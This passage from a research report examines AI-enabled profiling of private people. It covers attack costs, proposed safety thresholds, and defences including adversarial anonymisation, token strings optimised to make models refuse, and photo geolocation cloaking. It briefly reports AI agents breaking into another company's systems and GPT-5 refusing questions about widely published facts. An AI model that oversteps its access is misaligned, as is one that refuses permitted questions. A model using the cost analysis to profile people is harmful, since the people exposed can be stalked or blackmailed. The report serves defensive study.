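| Investigations that answer 55% of the questions | About 350, at $284 | 6,250, at $16 |
| Full dossiers | About 45, at roughly $2,200 | 1,000, at $100 |

The first row uses measured costs, but from only seven volunteers. The $2,200 in the second row is based on the volunteers' guess of 30 hours, so the 45 could easily be off by a factor of two.

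If the volunteers were typical, 27% of the people profiled would consider the findings capable of serious harm. That is 270 people among the agent's 1,000 dossiers, but only 12 among the 45 that humans could write, if the human dossiers were equally revealing. An attacker who wanted to read all 1,000 would spend another $20,000, at an hour per dossier and $20 an hour. A blackmailer would more likely have a model pick out the most damaging paragraph from each.

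Whether an attack is worth making depends on a simple break-even rule. An attack pays when

p × V > c

where p is the chance that it succeeds, V is what success is worth to the attacker, and c is the full cost, including the attacker's time and the risk of punishment. The target must therefore be worth more than c / p. Suppose that one attempt in a hundred succeeds (an invented figure) and that the investigation is the only cost. At $284, only targets worth more than $28,400 are profitable. At $16, the limit is $1,600. Few people could quickly find $28,400 for a blackmailer, but a large share of adults in rich countries could find $1,600.

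By this rule, an attacker could also get more from the money by spending it in two steps. In 2023, GPT-4 could profile a short posting history for 4 cents. At that price, an attacker could screen 100,000 people who post under their own names for $4,000, then spend the remaining $96,000 on dossiers about the 960 who look most vulnerable. If screening raised the success rate from 1% to 3%, the break-even value for a dossier would fall from $10,000 to about $3,500, including the cost of screening.

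The price of an investigation matters much less to a stalker, who is looking for one particular person and will spend weekends on the search. The relevant uplift for a stalker is a higher chance of success or fewer hours of work. Cheaper investigations mainly help governments that want to watch everyone and people, such as scammers, who don't care who their victims are.

### Falling prices and fixed thresholds

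*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Nobody has measured whether the cost of investigating a person falls at the same rate. If it does, the $16 investigation would cost $1.23 after a year and about 10 cents after two. At a 1% success rate, the break-even value would drop from $1,600 to $123 in the first year.

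The fall would probably be smaller, because some of the agent's costs are fees for databases and searches, which needn't get cheaper when models do. If d is the part of the cost that stays fixed and m is the part that goes to the model, the cost after t years is

d + m / 13^t

Suppose, as an invented example, that $4 of the $16 goes on such fees. The cost then falls to $4.92 after one year and $4.07 after two, and hardly at all after that. The 13-fold figure is also an average, and the rate varies widely between tasks. In one of Epoch AI's examples, the price of answering a question in a science test fell 750-fold in under 18 months. It is less doubtful that costs will fall than how fast they will. Lermen and colleagues expect future models to make deanonymisation cheaper and more accurate, according to iTnews' *AI can unmask online users for just a few dollars each*.

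A threshold set in dollars becomes easier to cross as prices fall. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that can produce a dossier for less than $50, and tests a new model at $100. If the whole cost fell 13-fold a year, an equally capable system, perhaps even the same model after a price cut, would cross the threshold in a little over three months. OpenAI's framework calls for new tests when the company releases a frontier model or makes a significant change such as publishing a model's weights, but a price cut is not among its examples. A company using a dollar threshold would need to retest regularly or set a safety margin at least as large as the price fall it expects before the next test.

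### Five possible thresholds

No company has published a threshold for profiling, so the levels in this table are invented. They show what each kind of measure would have flagged. The dates show when the evidence appeared, and the ability may be older.

| Measure | Level | What would have crossed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on a benchmark | 80% of first guesses right on PersonalReddit | GPT-4, in 2023 |
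| Recall at fixed precision | Half of the targets named, at 90% precision | Lermen and colleagues' agent, in February 2026 |
| Cost per correct result | A tenth of a professional's price for the same score | Paleka and colleagues' agent, in December 2026 |
| People exposed per dollar | Ten members of a sensitive group per dollar | Probably Meta's Muse, in September 2026 |
| Severity-weighted harm | One person per $1,000 who sees a risk of serious harm | Paleka and colleagues' agent, in December 2026 |

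A threshold based on benchmark accuracy would give the earliest warning, but not a very useful one. GPT-4 passed it in 2023, and probably every leading model since then would too. The test can't distinguish a chatbot that guesses someone's city from an agent that uncovers an affair.

Recall at fixed precision is closer to what an attacker cares about, but it depends heavily on who the targets are and how large the candidate pool is. The system that Lermen and colleagues built to search a fixed pool found 68% of its targets among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000, both at 90% precision. A company could therefore stay under a 60% limit by testing on the larger pool. The threshold would have to specify the targets, the pool and the share of targets with no match.

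Cost per correct result captures the most important change, but it requires a definition of "correct". If a correct dossier must have no errors, almost none qualify, since nearly 97% of the volunteers found a mistake. Defining "correct" as reaching a fixed score on a set of questions works better. The choice of task also matters. In 2023, GPT-4 was already about 100 times cheaper than human labellers at inferring simple attributes, so a threshold based on that task would have been crossed three years earlier than one based on investigations.

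Counting people exposed per dollar would have flagged Muse, which returned between 10 and 100 accounts when journalists asked it for people in vulnerable groups. This assumes that one request costs the user less than a dollar and that most of the accounts were correct, which nobody has checked. Muse's advantage came largely from its access to Facebook and Instagram. Because the measure reflects a product's data as much as its model, it is a good test for a product launch but a poor one for a model on its own.

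Severity-weighted harm tries to count what people actually lose. In its simplest form, it is the number of people an attacker can reach with a given budget, multiplied by the average severity of what the attacker learns about each. Everything then depends on the severity weights. Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, propose a set of weights for photographs:

- 330 for something that identifies a person by itself, such as a recognisable face or a passport number
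- 30 for a full name or a sensitive fact such as a diagnosis
- 5 for details that are harmless alone but identifying in combination, such as age, occupation and clues to location
- 1 for mostly harmless context, such as a home interior

They chose the weights so that one item from a higher level always outweighs everything from the levels below it. This gives a clear ranking but undercuts their aim of capturing the harm from combining details. On their final scale from 0 to 1, a photo showing only combinable details scores below 0.514 however many it shows, even though a birth date, sex and postcode together are enough to identify most Americans. A photo showing a medical condition scores at least 0.514, even if nothing in it reveals whose condition it is.

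The weights also produce odd results when applied to a budget, a use that Tsaprazlis and colleagues don't propose. At 4 cents each, $100,000 buys 2.5 million of the simple 2023 profiles. If each revealed only a home city, with a weight of 5, the total harm would be 12.5 million. The 270 people the agent seriously exposed, at 330 each, would total 89,100. By this count the cheap profiles do 140 times as much damage, which most people would find hard to believe. To reverse the ranking, one serious exposure would have to count for more than about 9,000 revealed home cities. That may well be right, but it is a value judgement that no experiment can settle.

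Automating the severity ratings would not help much at present. Tsaprazlis and colleagues found that leading models systematically underestimate the risks of combining details. On judgements about details that can be combined, models agreed with human annotators only 57% to 59% of the time, while people agreed with each other 80% of the time.

The best available compromise is probably to measure the cost of using a language model to obtain one fact that a consenting volunteer confirms and rates as seriously harmful, and to compare it with the cost for an investigator using 2021 tools. This avoids counting minor facts such as home cities. However, every serious test needs new volunteers, and people with the most to hide rarely sign up.

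### What the safety frameworks cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves. A risk must meet five criteria to be tracked, and profiling plausibly meets four: there is a clear route from the ability to the harm, researchers can measure it, the scale and cost are new, and the harm can't be undone, since a blackmailer can't be made to forget a secret. Profiling fails on severity, because OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For example, 200 million victims would each have to lose $1,000 for the damage to reach $200 billion.

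The framework says that OpenAI's other safety work covers many of the lesser harms that fail this test, and that the high bar is meant to give the gravest risks the attention they deserve. OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in 2025 for the same reason, and said it would address persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

A related risk returned a year later, apparently because of regulation. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its risk tiers cover cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and loss of control, but not privacy or profiling. Its severity threshold is much lower than the first framework's. According to Blockport's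 *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Mass profiling would still be unlikely to qualify, because the frauds it enabled would be separate incidents.

Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks. The version that took effect in July requires the company to write risk reports and sets rules for outside review of them, but it has no section on privacy or profiling. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability levels for weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research, and discusses models that might undermine human control. It doesn't set a capability level for investigating private people.

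The European code names the same four risks as OpenAI's second framework, but companies that sign it must also look for other systemic risks. Under the EU's AI Act, these include large-scale harm to fundamental rights, which in EU law include privacy and data protection. A framework document from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines systemic risk in almost the same way. A company could therefore list mass profiling as a systemic risk today, but the code largely leaves that judgement to the company.

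System cards, the reports companies publish about testing a new model, sometimes cover personal data. OpenAI's 2025 card for deep research, a ChatGPT feature that compiles long reports from the web, acknowledges that the feature could gather scattered information about a private person, and describes tests of whether it refused such requests. A refusal test measures whether a model is willing to help, not how much it could find or at what price, so it can't show whether the model has crossed an uplift threshold.

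### Should companies add a profiling threshold?

According to 爱范儿, Paleka and colleagues think AI companies should prioritize preventing the use of their models for intrusive investigations of ordinary people, and should test for this capability before release, as they already do for hacking. The test would be cheap by the industry's standards. At the published prices, 140 dossiers cost about $14,000, and paying investigators for seven subjects would add a few thousand dollars. Companies can also run versions that don't refuse, and can test models before anyone else has access to them, while outside researchers usually find out what a model can do only after the public has it.

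Cybersecurity offers a precedent for a threshold that has consequences. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. The announcement said this meant that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A profiling level could use similar wording, for example that the model can find seriously harmful facts about most private people, without guidance, for less than a tenth of an investigator's fee. OpenAI may have an opportunity to add such a level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is rewriting its framework after its agents broke into another company's systems.

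One argument against a threshold is that profiling has many good uses, such as reuniting relatives, checking a business partner or exposing a corrupt official. It also relies on ordinary research skills, so a company can't remove the ability without making the model worse at most other things. These are strong objections to withholding models that cross the threshold, but much weaker objections to milder responses, such as limiting how many private people one account can look up or monitoring for bulk searches. A threshold for profiling should probably trigger measures like these.

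Another objection is that catastrophe frameworks should cover only catastrophes, because testing and monitoring use staff and computing power. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. If a company applied the same safeguards to every serious misuse, it would have less attention for threats like bioweapons. But this objection is about where to set the threshold, and a separate policy with a lower bar for severity would answer it. Harm to one person at a time can also become a public danger when the attacker is a government, and a count of deaths or dollars would miss most of that danger. Paleka and colleagues warn that, without legal limits, AI gives governments unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy.

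If only a few companies restrict profiling, determined attackers will switch to other models. Open-weight models are the hardest problem because their developers can't monitor or restrict them. One such model, Kimi K3, named some people from memory in Wen and Li's tests. OpenAI's framework, in the risk categories it tracks, allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must remain more protective than the other developer.

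Even so, attackers who switch need some technical skill, paid access to data and a working agent, while Muse users need only type a request. Restricting popular products would therefore mainly reduce casual misuse. Even where restrictions would not help, testing would show regulators and the public how cheap an investigation has become before someone investigates people without their consent.

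## Defences that change or withhold the data

Because a model can only draw inferences from available material, people can protect themselves by altering their posts and photos before sharing them, and platforms can make posts harder to collect. In principle, these defences still work when the attacker uses an open-weight model that no company monitors. But most tests so far cover a single post, profile or photo, and a determined attacker usually has more.

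### Removing names, places and dates

An obvious first defence is to delete the words that identify someone. Staab and colleagues tried this on PersonalReddit, their dataset of labelled Reddit profiles, using a commercial Microsoft Azure tool that scans text for places, people, organisations, events, dates, ages and sums of money. They deleted everything the tool flagged with more than 40% confidence, including words such as "husband". GPT-4's accuracy at guessing location fell only from about 86% to 55%.

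The tool helped most where the writer stated the fact outright. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on the five attributes the tool covers.

| Hardness of the inference | Original text | After the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (stated outright) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 (often needs a search) | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

The drop is 41 points at level 1 but 8 points at level 5 because the tool removes only certain kinds of words, while GPT-4 uses anything that carries information. The hook-turn comment, for example, contains no place name for the tool to delete. Level 4 fits this explanation too, because its clues are often the names of local events or drinks that a human would have to look up, and the tool removes names.

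The drop at level 5 is weak evidence by itself because it is a difference of only one answer. The trend across levels 1 to 3 is more reliable. GPT-4 still got 44% of the stated facts right after the tool had tried to delete them, probably because the tool missed some and other comments in the same profile gave away the rest.

### Letting a model find the clues

If a language model can spot clues that a word filter misses, it can also help to remove them. In 2025 the same research team proposed adversarial anonymisation, which works as a loop:

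1. One model plays the attacker. It reads the text, guesses an attribute and explains which clues led to the guess.
2. Another model receives the text and the explanation and rewrites the revealing parts, changing as little as possible. It may make a detail vaguer but may not invent one, so "my husband" can become "my partner" but not "my wife".
3. The first model guesses again from the new text.
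4. The loop ends when the guesser's confidence falls below a set level, when a round changes nothing, or after five rounds.

The same model can play both roles. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) retested this method and built a stronger version called TRACE, which gives the rewriting model two extra hints. One is a list of the 10 to 30 words that a small open model draws on most as it begins its answer, as measured by attention weights. The other is a step-by-step account of how the guesser reached its conclusion, with the evidence for each step. In a test with GPT-3.5, the guesses were 37% accurate with neither hint, about 31% with either one and 27% with both.

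The next table shows how often the attacker's first guess was right when GPT-4o did the anonymising.

| Text | Attacker | No defence | Original loop | TRACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short synthetic comments | GPT-4o | 71.2% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| SynthPAI | GPT-4o | 70.6% | 41.9% | 33.9% |
| SynthPAI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5% | 43.9% | 34.7% |
| Real Reddit posts | GPT-4o | 78.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% |

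Both methods do much better than deleting names. The last row is the most realistic but also the least certain, because it appears to be based on only 70 labels (its percentages are all multiples of one seventieth). If so, GPT-4o got 55 right without a defence, 29 after the original loop and 21 after TRACE.

Anonymisation protects less well against an attacker who accepts a shortlist of guesses. On the short comments, with GPT-3.5 as both attacker and anonymiser, TRACE reduced the accuracy of the first guess to 27%, but the right answer was still among the first three guesses 56% of the time. Part of that 56% is trivial, because three guesses at someone's sex will almost always include the right answer.

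The protection also varies widely between attributes. Against Llama 2, TRACE lowered accuracy on location from 74% to 7% and on place of birth from 84% to 15%. Accuracy on sex fell from 79% to 53%, which is about chance, so no rewriting could do much better. But accuracy on income fell only from 51% to 41%. Income may be harder to hide because hints about it run through everything a person writes about shopping, holidays and rent, whereas someone can hide their city by making a few nouns vaguer.

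Rewriting text to hide private facts also removes some of its meaning. Yan and colleagues had a language model score the rewritten texts for meaning, readability and invented content. With GPT-4o as the rewriter, the original loop scored 88% and TRACE 87%. With the weaker GPT-3.5, they scored 92% and 81%. These scores seem too high given the paper's own example, in which a man in Montreal remembers his teenage love of the Bond films. After TRACE, the films are "famous movies", the gadgets are "different possibilities" and the man is "a person in a city". Few people would want to post the result. The attacker then guessed that the writer was a woman, which counts as a success for the defence, though by then the guess was close to random.

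A more basic weakness is that the loop stops when one particular model can no longer infer anything, though a stronger model might. Yan and colleagues' results allow a rough check, because they also ran TRACE with GPT-3.5 in the loop and then attacked the resulting SynthPAI texts with stronger models. GPT-3.5 got 32% right, GPT-4o 41% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 42%. The stronger models had also been more accurate before the defence, and the relative cuts in accuracy were similar, at 44%, 42% and 38%, so most of the protection carried over.

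That is reassuring about models of roughly the same generation, but less so about future ones, since a post stays online and attackers can run next year's model on it. The guesser in the loop also sees only the text that the user wants to protect, while a real attacker may have the user's older posts too. Khan and colleagues found in their deletion test that older posts often reveal the same attribute.

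### Text that makes a model refuse

The second half of *Stop Tracking Me* takes a different approach. Instead of removing clues, it adds a string of characters to the post that makes a model decline to answer. A search program finds the string by trial and error. It starts with a handwritten phrase, swaps a few tokens for random ones, and keeps the change if this score rises:

score = log p("I") + 5 × log p("cannot" or "apologize", after "I")

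Here p is the probability that the attacker's model begins its reply with those words. The program first raises the probability of "I" to 80%, then that of the second word to 55%, taking up to 10,000 steps for each. A string that works on one post often works on others, either unchanged or after a few more steps.

On small open models, the string alone reduced accuracy from 54% to 2% for the smallest Llama 2 and from 57% to zero for Llama 3.1. An attacker who guesses at random whenever the model refuses would still be right about 14% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 tended to answer even after starting to refuse. For such models, the researchers searched instead for strings that produce a wrong answer, and accuracy fell from 58% to 10%.

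The method assumes that the defender can read the probabilities that the attacker's model assigns to its next words. Anyone can do that with an open model on their own computer, but Yan and colleagues treat it as impossible for closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, and they report no results for the string on either. Their main claim, that accuracy falls from around 50% to below 5%, therefore applies only to open models, and the largest in the main comparison has 13 billion parameters.

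The defender doesn't need the attacker's exact model. A string optimised on three Llama models also worked on two newer ones that weren't used in the optimisation, cutting accuracy from 54% to zero on one and from 33% to 7% on the other. But both are also Llama models, and an attacker could use a model from another company.

Attackers can also clean the text first. When the researchers cut up to 64 characters off the end, accuracy on Llama 2 rose from 2% to 27%, half of what it was without any defence. Trimming barely worked on Llama 3.1, but asking GPT-4o to remove odd-looking text raised accuracy on that model from zero to 34%. Since this takes one extra request, the string mainly protects against attackers who don't expect it. Human readers would also see the string, a social drawback that the paper's 98% similarity score doesn't measure.

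### Noise and editing in photographs

Defences for photos follow the same two strategies, confusing the model or removing the clues. GeoShield, a leading example of the first, makes small changes to the pixels that people aren't meant to notice. A program calculates these changes using open image models, so that those models no longer pick up the features that reveal the location. The defence relies on the changes confusing the attacker's model in the same way.

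*GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) edits the picture instead. The paper observes that the most revealing clue is often small and in the background, such as a floor sign in Khmer script that places a photo in Cambodia. GeoCloak has two agents. The first lists the clues, rates how precisely each one identifies the location, and guesses where the photo was taken. The second edits the photo, starting with clues that reveal a lot but take up little space. It can erase an object, replace it, change the text on a sign, restyle the background or add something misleading. If a clue is too large to edit, it can add pixel noise.

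After each change, the system checks that the main objects are still there and that the picture still resembles the original. If not, it undoes the change and tries something else. In one case, two attempts to change a shop sign failed this check, so the system replaced a Moroccan-style sofa, and the first agent's guess changed from Morocco to Algeria. The process ends when the first agent names the wrong country, or after 20 turns. Hiding the country usually took five turns, compared with two for the city, because clues to the country are spread over the whole scene.

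*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) presents a third method, which partly regenerates the user's photo with a diffusion model, the kind of system that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. At each step, the method nudges the photo towards what a geolocation model associates with some other place, such as Australia. This changes textures and shapes, which should fool unfamiliar models better than changes to individual pixels.

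Both papers compare their method with GeoShield:

| Measure and attacker | No defence | GeoShield | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City named correctly, average of 11 attacks | 41.2% | 19.7% | 9.9% (GeoCloak) |
| City named correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.3% | 33.2% | 13.8% (GeoCloak) |
| Within 1 km, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 14.9% | 3.0% (diffusion) |
| Within 25 km, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.1% | 56.1% | 46.4% (diffusion) |
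| Within 25 km, GPT-5 | 59.3% | 48.2% | 33.2% (diffusion) |

The first two rows use different photos from the last three, so the table doesn't show how GeoCloak compares with the diffusion method on the same pictures. The GeoShield figures come from two teams with competing methods to promote, but both agree that GeoShield gives limited protection against Google's strongest models.

The diffusion method hides the street much better than the city. On DoxBench photos showing both a person and a home or its surroundings, it brought accuracy within 1 km below 5% for all five models tested, but between 18% and 46% of guesses still fell within 25 km. The method may be enough for someone who fears an unwanted visitor, but not for someone who wants to hide which city they have moved to. At 25 km, an older noise method called M-Attack did slightly better against GPT-5. An optional version of the diffusion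 method repaints houses, trees and plants to disguise the country as well, but in a small test the models still named the right country for at least half of the pictures for which they gave an answer.

GeoCloak's protection carried over well to models it had not used to check the photos. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge when a photo was safe, and that model then named the city for 9.5% of the photos. Under the same simple prompt, GPT-5.4 named it for 12.2% and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro for 13.8%. On one of the four photo collections, the accuracy of GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation tool, dropped from 31% to 6%. Editing accounted for most of the protection on that collection. Editing alone cut average accuracy from 24% to 5%, while noise alone cut it to 15%.

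### Damage, cost and informed attackers

The noise methods left visible flaws in the photos, including floating text, warped objects and disembodied heads, although the noise was supposed to be invisible. Two people rated 100 photos from each method without knowing which method had produced them. On a five-point scale for overall quality, GeoCloak scored 4.4, GeoShield 2.5 and M-Attack 2.6. Three raters gave the diffusion method average scores above 4.85 for naturalness and for similarity to the original.

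Wu and colleagues also report an automatic similarity score of 0.92 for GeoCloak and 0.42 for GeoShield. This comparison is less fair than the human ratings because GeoCloak discards edits that score below 0.85 on the same kind of measure, while GeoShield works by disrupting the image features that the score compares.

If GeoCloak changes a shop sign or adds a decoy, the photo may look natural, but it shows something that was never there. That hardly matters for a holiday photo, but it would mislead people in a rental advert or a news report.

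GeoCloak costs a median of 32 cents and takes about 8 minutes per photo, which is reasonable for one photo but not for thousands. The diffusion method takes two minutes on a good graphics card. GeoCloak also needs the photo's true location, which users have to send to an AI company along with the unprotected photo unless they run open models on their own hardware. The fully open version worked nearly as well in the one test reported, leaving average accuracy at 7.4% instead of 4.0%.

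Attackers may know that people use such tools. Wu and colleagues told the attacking models that a photo might contain manipulated clues and that they should discard any that conflicted. Accuracy rose from 11% to 16% on protected photos but fell from 43.4% to 41.6% on untouched ones. Because of this drop, the researchers conclude that an attacker can't use the warning blindly. But the drop is small, so a sensible attacker might well include the warning every time.

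Purification, which removes adversarial changes by partly regenerating the photo, weakens the diffusion method much more than ordinary resizing and compression do. In a small test, Claude Opus 4.5 located none of the protected photos to within 1 km before purification and 13% afterwards, compared with 20% of unprotected photos that had also been purified.

GeoCloak's 9.9% figure excludes photos dominated by a world-famous landmark, because people who post those presumably want others to know where they are. Such photos made up between 21% and 55% of each collection and were much easier to locate. The assumption is reasonable for someone posing at the Eiffel Tower, but even that person may want to hide the trip from an employer. All these tests also evaluate each photo separately, whereas an attacker can use one unprotected photo of a street even if the owner has protected nine others.

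### What people manage alone

Most people will not run an agent on every post, so their own judgement of what a post reveals matters. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested this judgement with 240 American adults. Each participant read four short comments from SynthPAI and rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of eight attributes. Only one could be inferred from each comment, though participants didn't know that.

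On average, participants recognised the inferable attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Those who used chatbots every day did no better than those who rarely did.

The researchers calculated a second score that gives credit for ruling out the wrong attributes. Participants averaged 0.58, which the paper describes as 45% above the 0.4 expected from random answers. This comparison overstates their performance. Half of the score depends on the inferable attribute and half on the other seven, so anyone who marked all eight as unlikely would get 0.5 without reading the comment.

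Participants then learned which attribute the comment revealed and tried to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites stopped the model from inferring the attribute. ChatGPT, given a simple instruction, succeeded with 50% of the comments. Rescriber, a tool that replaces personal details in prompts, succeeded with 24% when it substituted placeholders and 12% when it used more general words. Rescriber's figures count only the comments in which it found something to change. Its designers built it to catch explicit details, so it has the same problem as the Azure tool.

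One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace", but few famous palaces have such a ghost, and the model still inferred Munich. One participant's rewrite worked because it obscured the combination of clues and not just the name, calling the palace a local ghost-story spot and the monarch a man.

The researchers examined 124 of the rewrites to find out which strategies work. They picked roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so the success rates are useful only for comparing strategies with each other. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and succeeded 37% of the time. Deleting the clue succeeded 63% of the time, making it more general 67%, and making it ambiguous 71%, though the last figure rests on only 14 rewrites. Paraphrasing often fails because it keeps the clue. For example,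 a taxi driver who rewords a comment about driving people around still reveals that he drives people around.

Outside an experiment, people have to notice the problem before they can fix it. If they notice it 48% of the time and fix it in 28% of those cases, and the two are independent, they would protect about 13% of revealing comments. That estimate may be too high, because the participants knew the study was about privacy. But they were editing strangers' comments, and people may try harder with their own secrets.

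### Planting false facts

People can add false details to their public traces instead of removing true ones. One volunteer in the December 2026 study of AI-written dossiers tried this. According to 爱范儿, the volunteer kept the changes small and reversible so that other people wouldn't notice them. The volunteer thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, gave a false birth year and home town on social media, and slightly altered internship dates on LinkedIn.

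The agent compared these details with other sources and wrote in the dossier that the person was practising deliberate, mild obfuscation. Only the story about the girlfriend had any effect. Checking it added about 5% to the cost of the investigation, or $5 for a typical $100 dossier.

Some participants in *Beyond PII* had also added false information, and it worked in 7 of the 12 cases examined. It probably worked there because the model saw only one comment and had nothing to check it against. An agent that finds the true birth year in three places can easily discard a fourth source that gives a different year. Decoys can also backfire, since they reveal that the person has something to hide.

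This test used one volunteer and deliberately mild decoys, so it can't show that the strategy always fails. Someone who had claimed the same false home town for ten years, with friends who played along, might fool the agent. But few people could keep that up, and it would also mislead old friends and future employers.

### Limits on scraping and bulk export

Platforms can protect many people at once by limiting how fast anyone can collect posts, or by not offering whole archives for download. Supporters argue that such limits would restore some practical obscurity. 爱范儿 argues that platforms should reconsider what user data they keep and make public, and that the law should pay more attention to large-scale automated collection and analysis of public information.

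None of the experiments described so far compares the same attack with and without such limits, so we can only estimate their effect. AutoProfiler, Du and colleagues' profiling system, fetched ten posts per request from users who had written 857 posts on average, so it needed about 86 requests per person. Suppose a platform allowed each account 1,000 requests a day. A stalker could still collect one person's history in a day. Profiling a million people would take 86 million requests, which would take 1,000 accounts 86 days. Such a limit would therefore slow down mass profiling but would not protect someone from a stalker, and a patient attacker with enough fake accounts could get around it.

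Refusing to release data in bulk is more effective when nobody else has a copy. Researchers could identify people from AOL's search histories and Anthropic's interviews only because the companies had published them. Lermen and colleagues designed their matching system for such data. It connects people's identities across two collections of text, and an attacker who has both collections can run it without further access to the platforms they came from.

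New limits on access do little to protect old posts, because copies already exist. Staab and colleagues took their Reddit comments from the Pushshift archive, a version of which is publicly available on a dataset-sharing site. If a user deletes a comment from Reddit today, it stays in every copy made earlier. Some of what it reveals, such as a job or a relationship, will be out of date, but a birth year or home town doesn't change.

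People also have no control over what others publish about them. A university's list of prizewinners or a friend's party photos can reveal facts about someone who posts nothing. One volunteer's dossier included their father's disappearance many years earlier, which most of their friends didn't know about. Even if someone rewrites all their comments and edits all their photos, a cousin's family tree could still reveal their mother's maiden name.

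Limits on outsiders' access also don't apply to the platform itself, so Meta's Muse could still search Facebook and Instagram posts. If platforms shut out everyone else and sell such a search, only they will be able to profile their users at scale. Strict limits would hinder researchers who measure these risks, including those who built PersonalReddit from an archive. Platforms could exempt approved researchers, but they would then be choosing who gets to investigate them.

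## Refusals by the model, and whether they cover aggregation

Even where nobody can change or withhold the data, an AI company can train its models to decline requests to profile people. It shows the model many examples of requests to decline, or rewards it for declining them, and the model learns to recognise similar ones. The model mainly learns to judge single requests, but the harm from aggregation comes from a set of requests, each of which may be acceptable on its own.

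Suppose a library receives a donation with an unsigned letter. A librarian asks a model to summarise the letter, search for the history of a reading group it mentions, and compare the books it praises with reviews on the library's website. Librarians make requests like these every day, but together the answers might identify a donor who wanted to stay anonymous. The harm is slight if the librarian only wants to send a thank-you card, but the three requests would look the same if the letter were a complaint and the person reading it were angry.

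Limiting how much each answer reveals doesn't limit how much several answers reveal together. A model that declines any question whose answer would supply more than 10 of the 33 bits needed to identify one person would still give four answers of 8 bits each. If the clues are independent, they add up to 32 bits, which narrows the candidates to about two people. Lowering the limit to 5 bits would only raise the number of questions needed to seven, and it would stop the model from telling a tourist that a photo shows Melbourne.

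A model usually has access to the whole conversation, so it could in principle keep track of how much information about a person has accumulated across requests. Most refusal tests don't check whether it does, because they score one request at a time.

### How often models refuse

In 2023, Staab and colleagues counted refusals while testing whether models could infer personal attributes from Reddit comments. The models from Meta and OpenAI refused none of the requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals were for comments about sensitive topics such as domestic violence, which may have triggered an unrelated safety filter, so the 10.7% probably overstates how often privacy was the reason. A filter for upsetting topics would not protect a commuter whose complaint about an intersection reveals their location.

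Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, made a similar count for requests to profile named people. They gave each system the names and employers of 30 consenting computer scientists and asked for a profile of each. They tested models with and without web search, inside companies' "deep research" products, and inside their own agent. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

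| Model | No search | With search | Deep research product | The researchers' agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | – | 30% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | – | – |

The high refusal rates in the first column probably have little to do with privacy. A model without search knows almost nothing about most young researchers, and "I have no information about this person" may well count as declining to answer. The refusals disappeared once the model could search, but they should have become more common if privacy had been the reason.

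Gemini 2.5 Pro refused all 30 requests as a deep research product but only one of 30 inside the researchers' agent. The refusals therefore seem to come more from Google's product, perhaps from its instructions or filters, than from the model's training. GPT-4o, by contrast, refused more often inside the agent (nine of 30) than with search (none). A model's refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the system around it.

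It isn't obvious that the models should have refused, since students look up researchers' careers before choosing a supervisor and all 30 people had public academic pages. But when Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 30 volunteers with varied backgrounds and occupations, GPT-4.1 refused none of those requests either. A model can also answer without revealing much that is true. DeepSeek V3 with search refused nothing, but only 3% of the facts it stated were correct, so it mostly attached false claims to real names.

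AI companies' own tests have produced much higher refusal rates, but for a narrower kind of request. OpenAI reported in its 2023 system card for GPT-4V that it could get the model to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify a person in a photo. Its 2024 card for GPT-4o reported that training had raised correct refusals to identify a speaker by voice from 83% to 98%. Both tests use explicit requests for an identity, so a model can do very well on them and still infer a stranger's income from forum posts whenever asked.

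These refusals also have a downside. *ToolSmith* (2026), a study of agents that search with text and images, found that GPT-5 declined to answer some questions about who was in a photo or where a researcher worked, even when the answer was a widely published fact about a public figure. The scoring counted each refusal as an error, and on some benchmarks GPT-5 scored below an open model with 8 billion parameters.

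### What a refusal can leave behind

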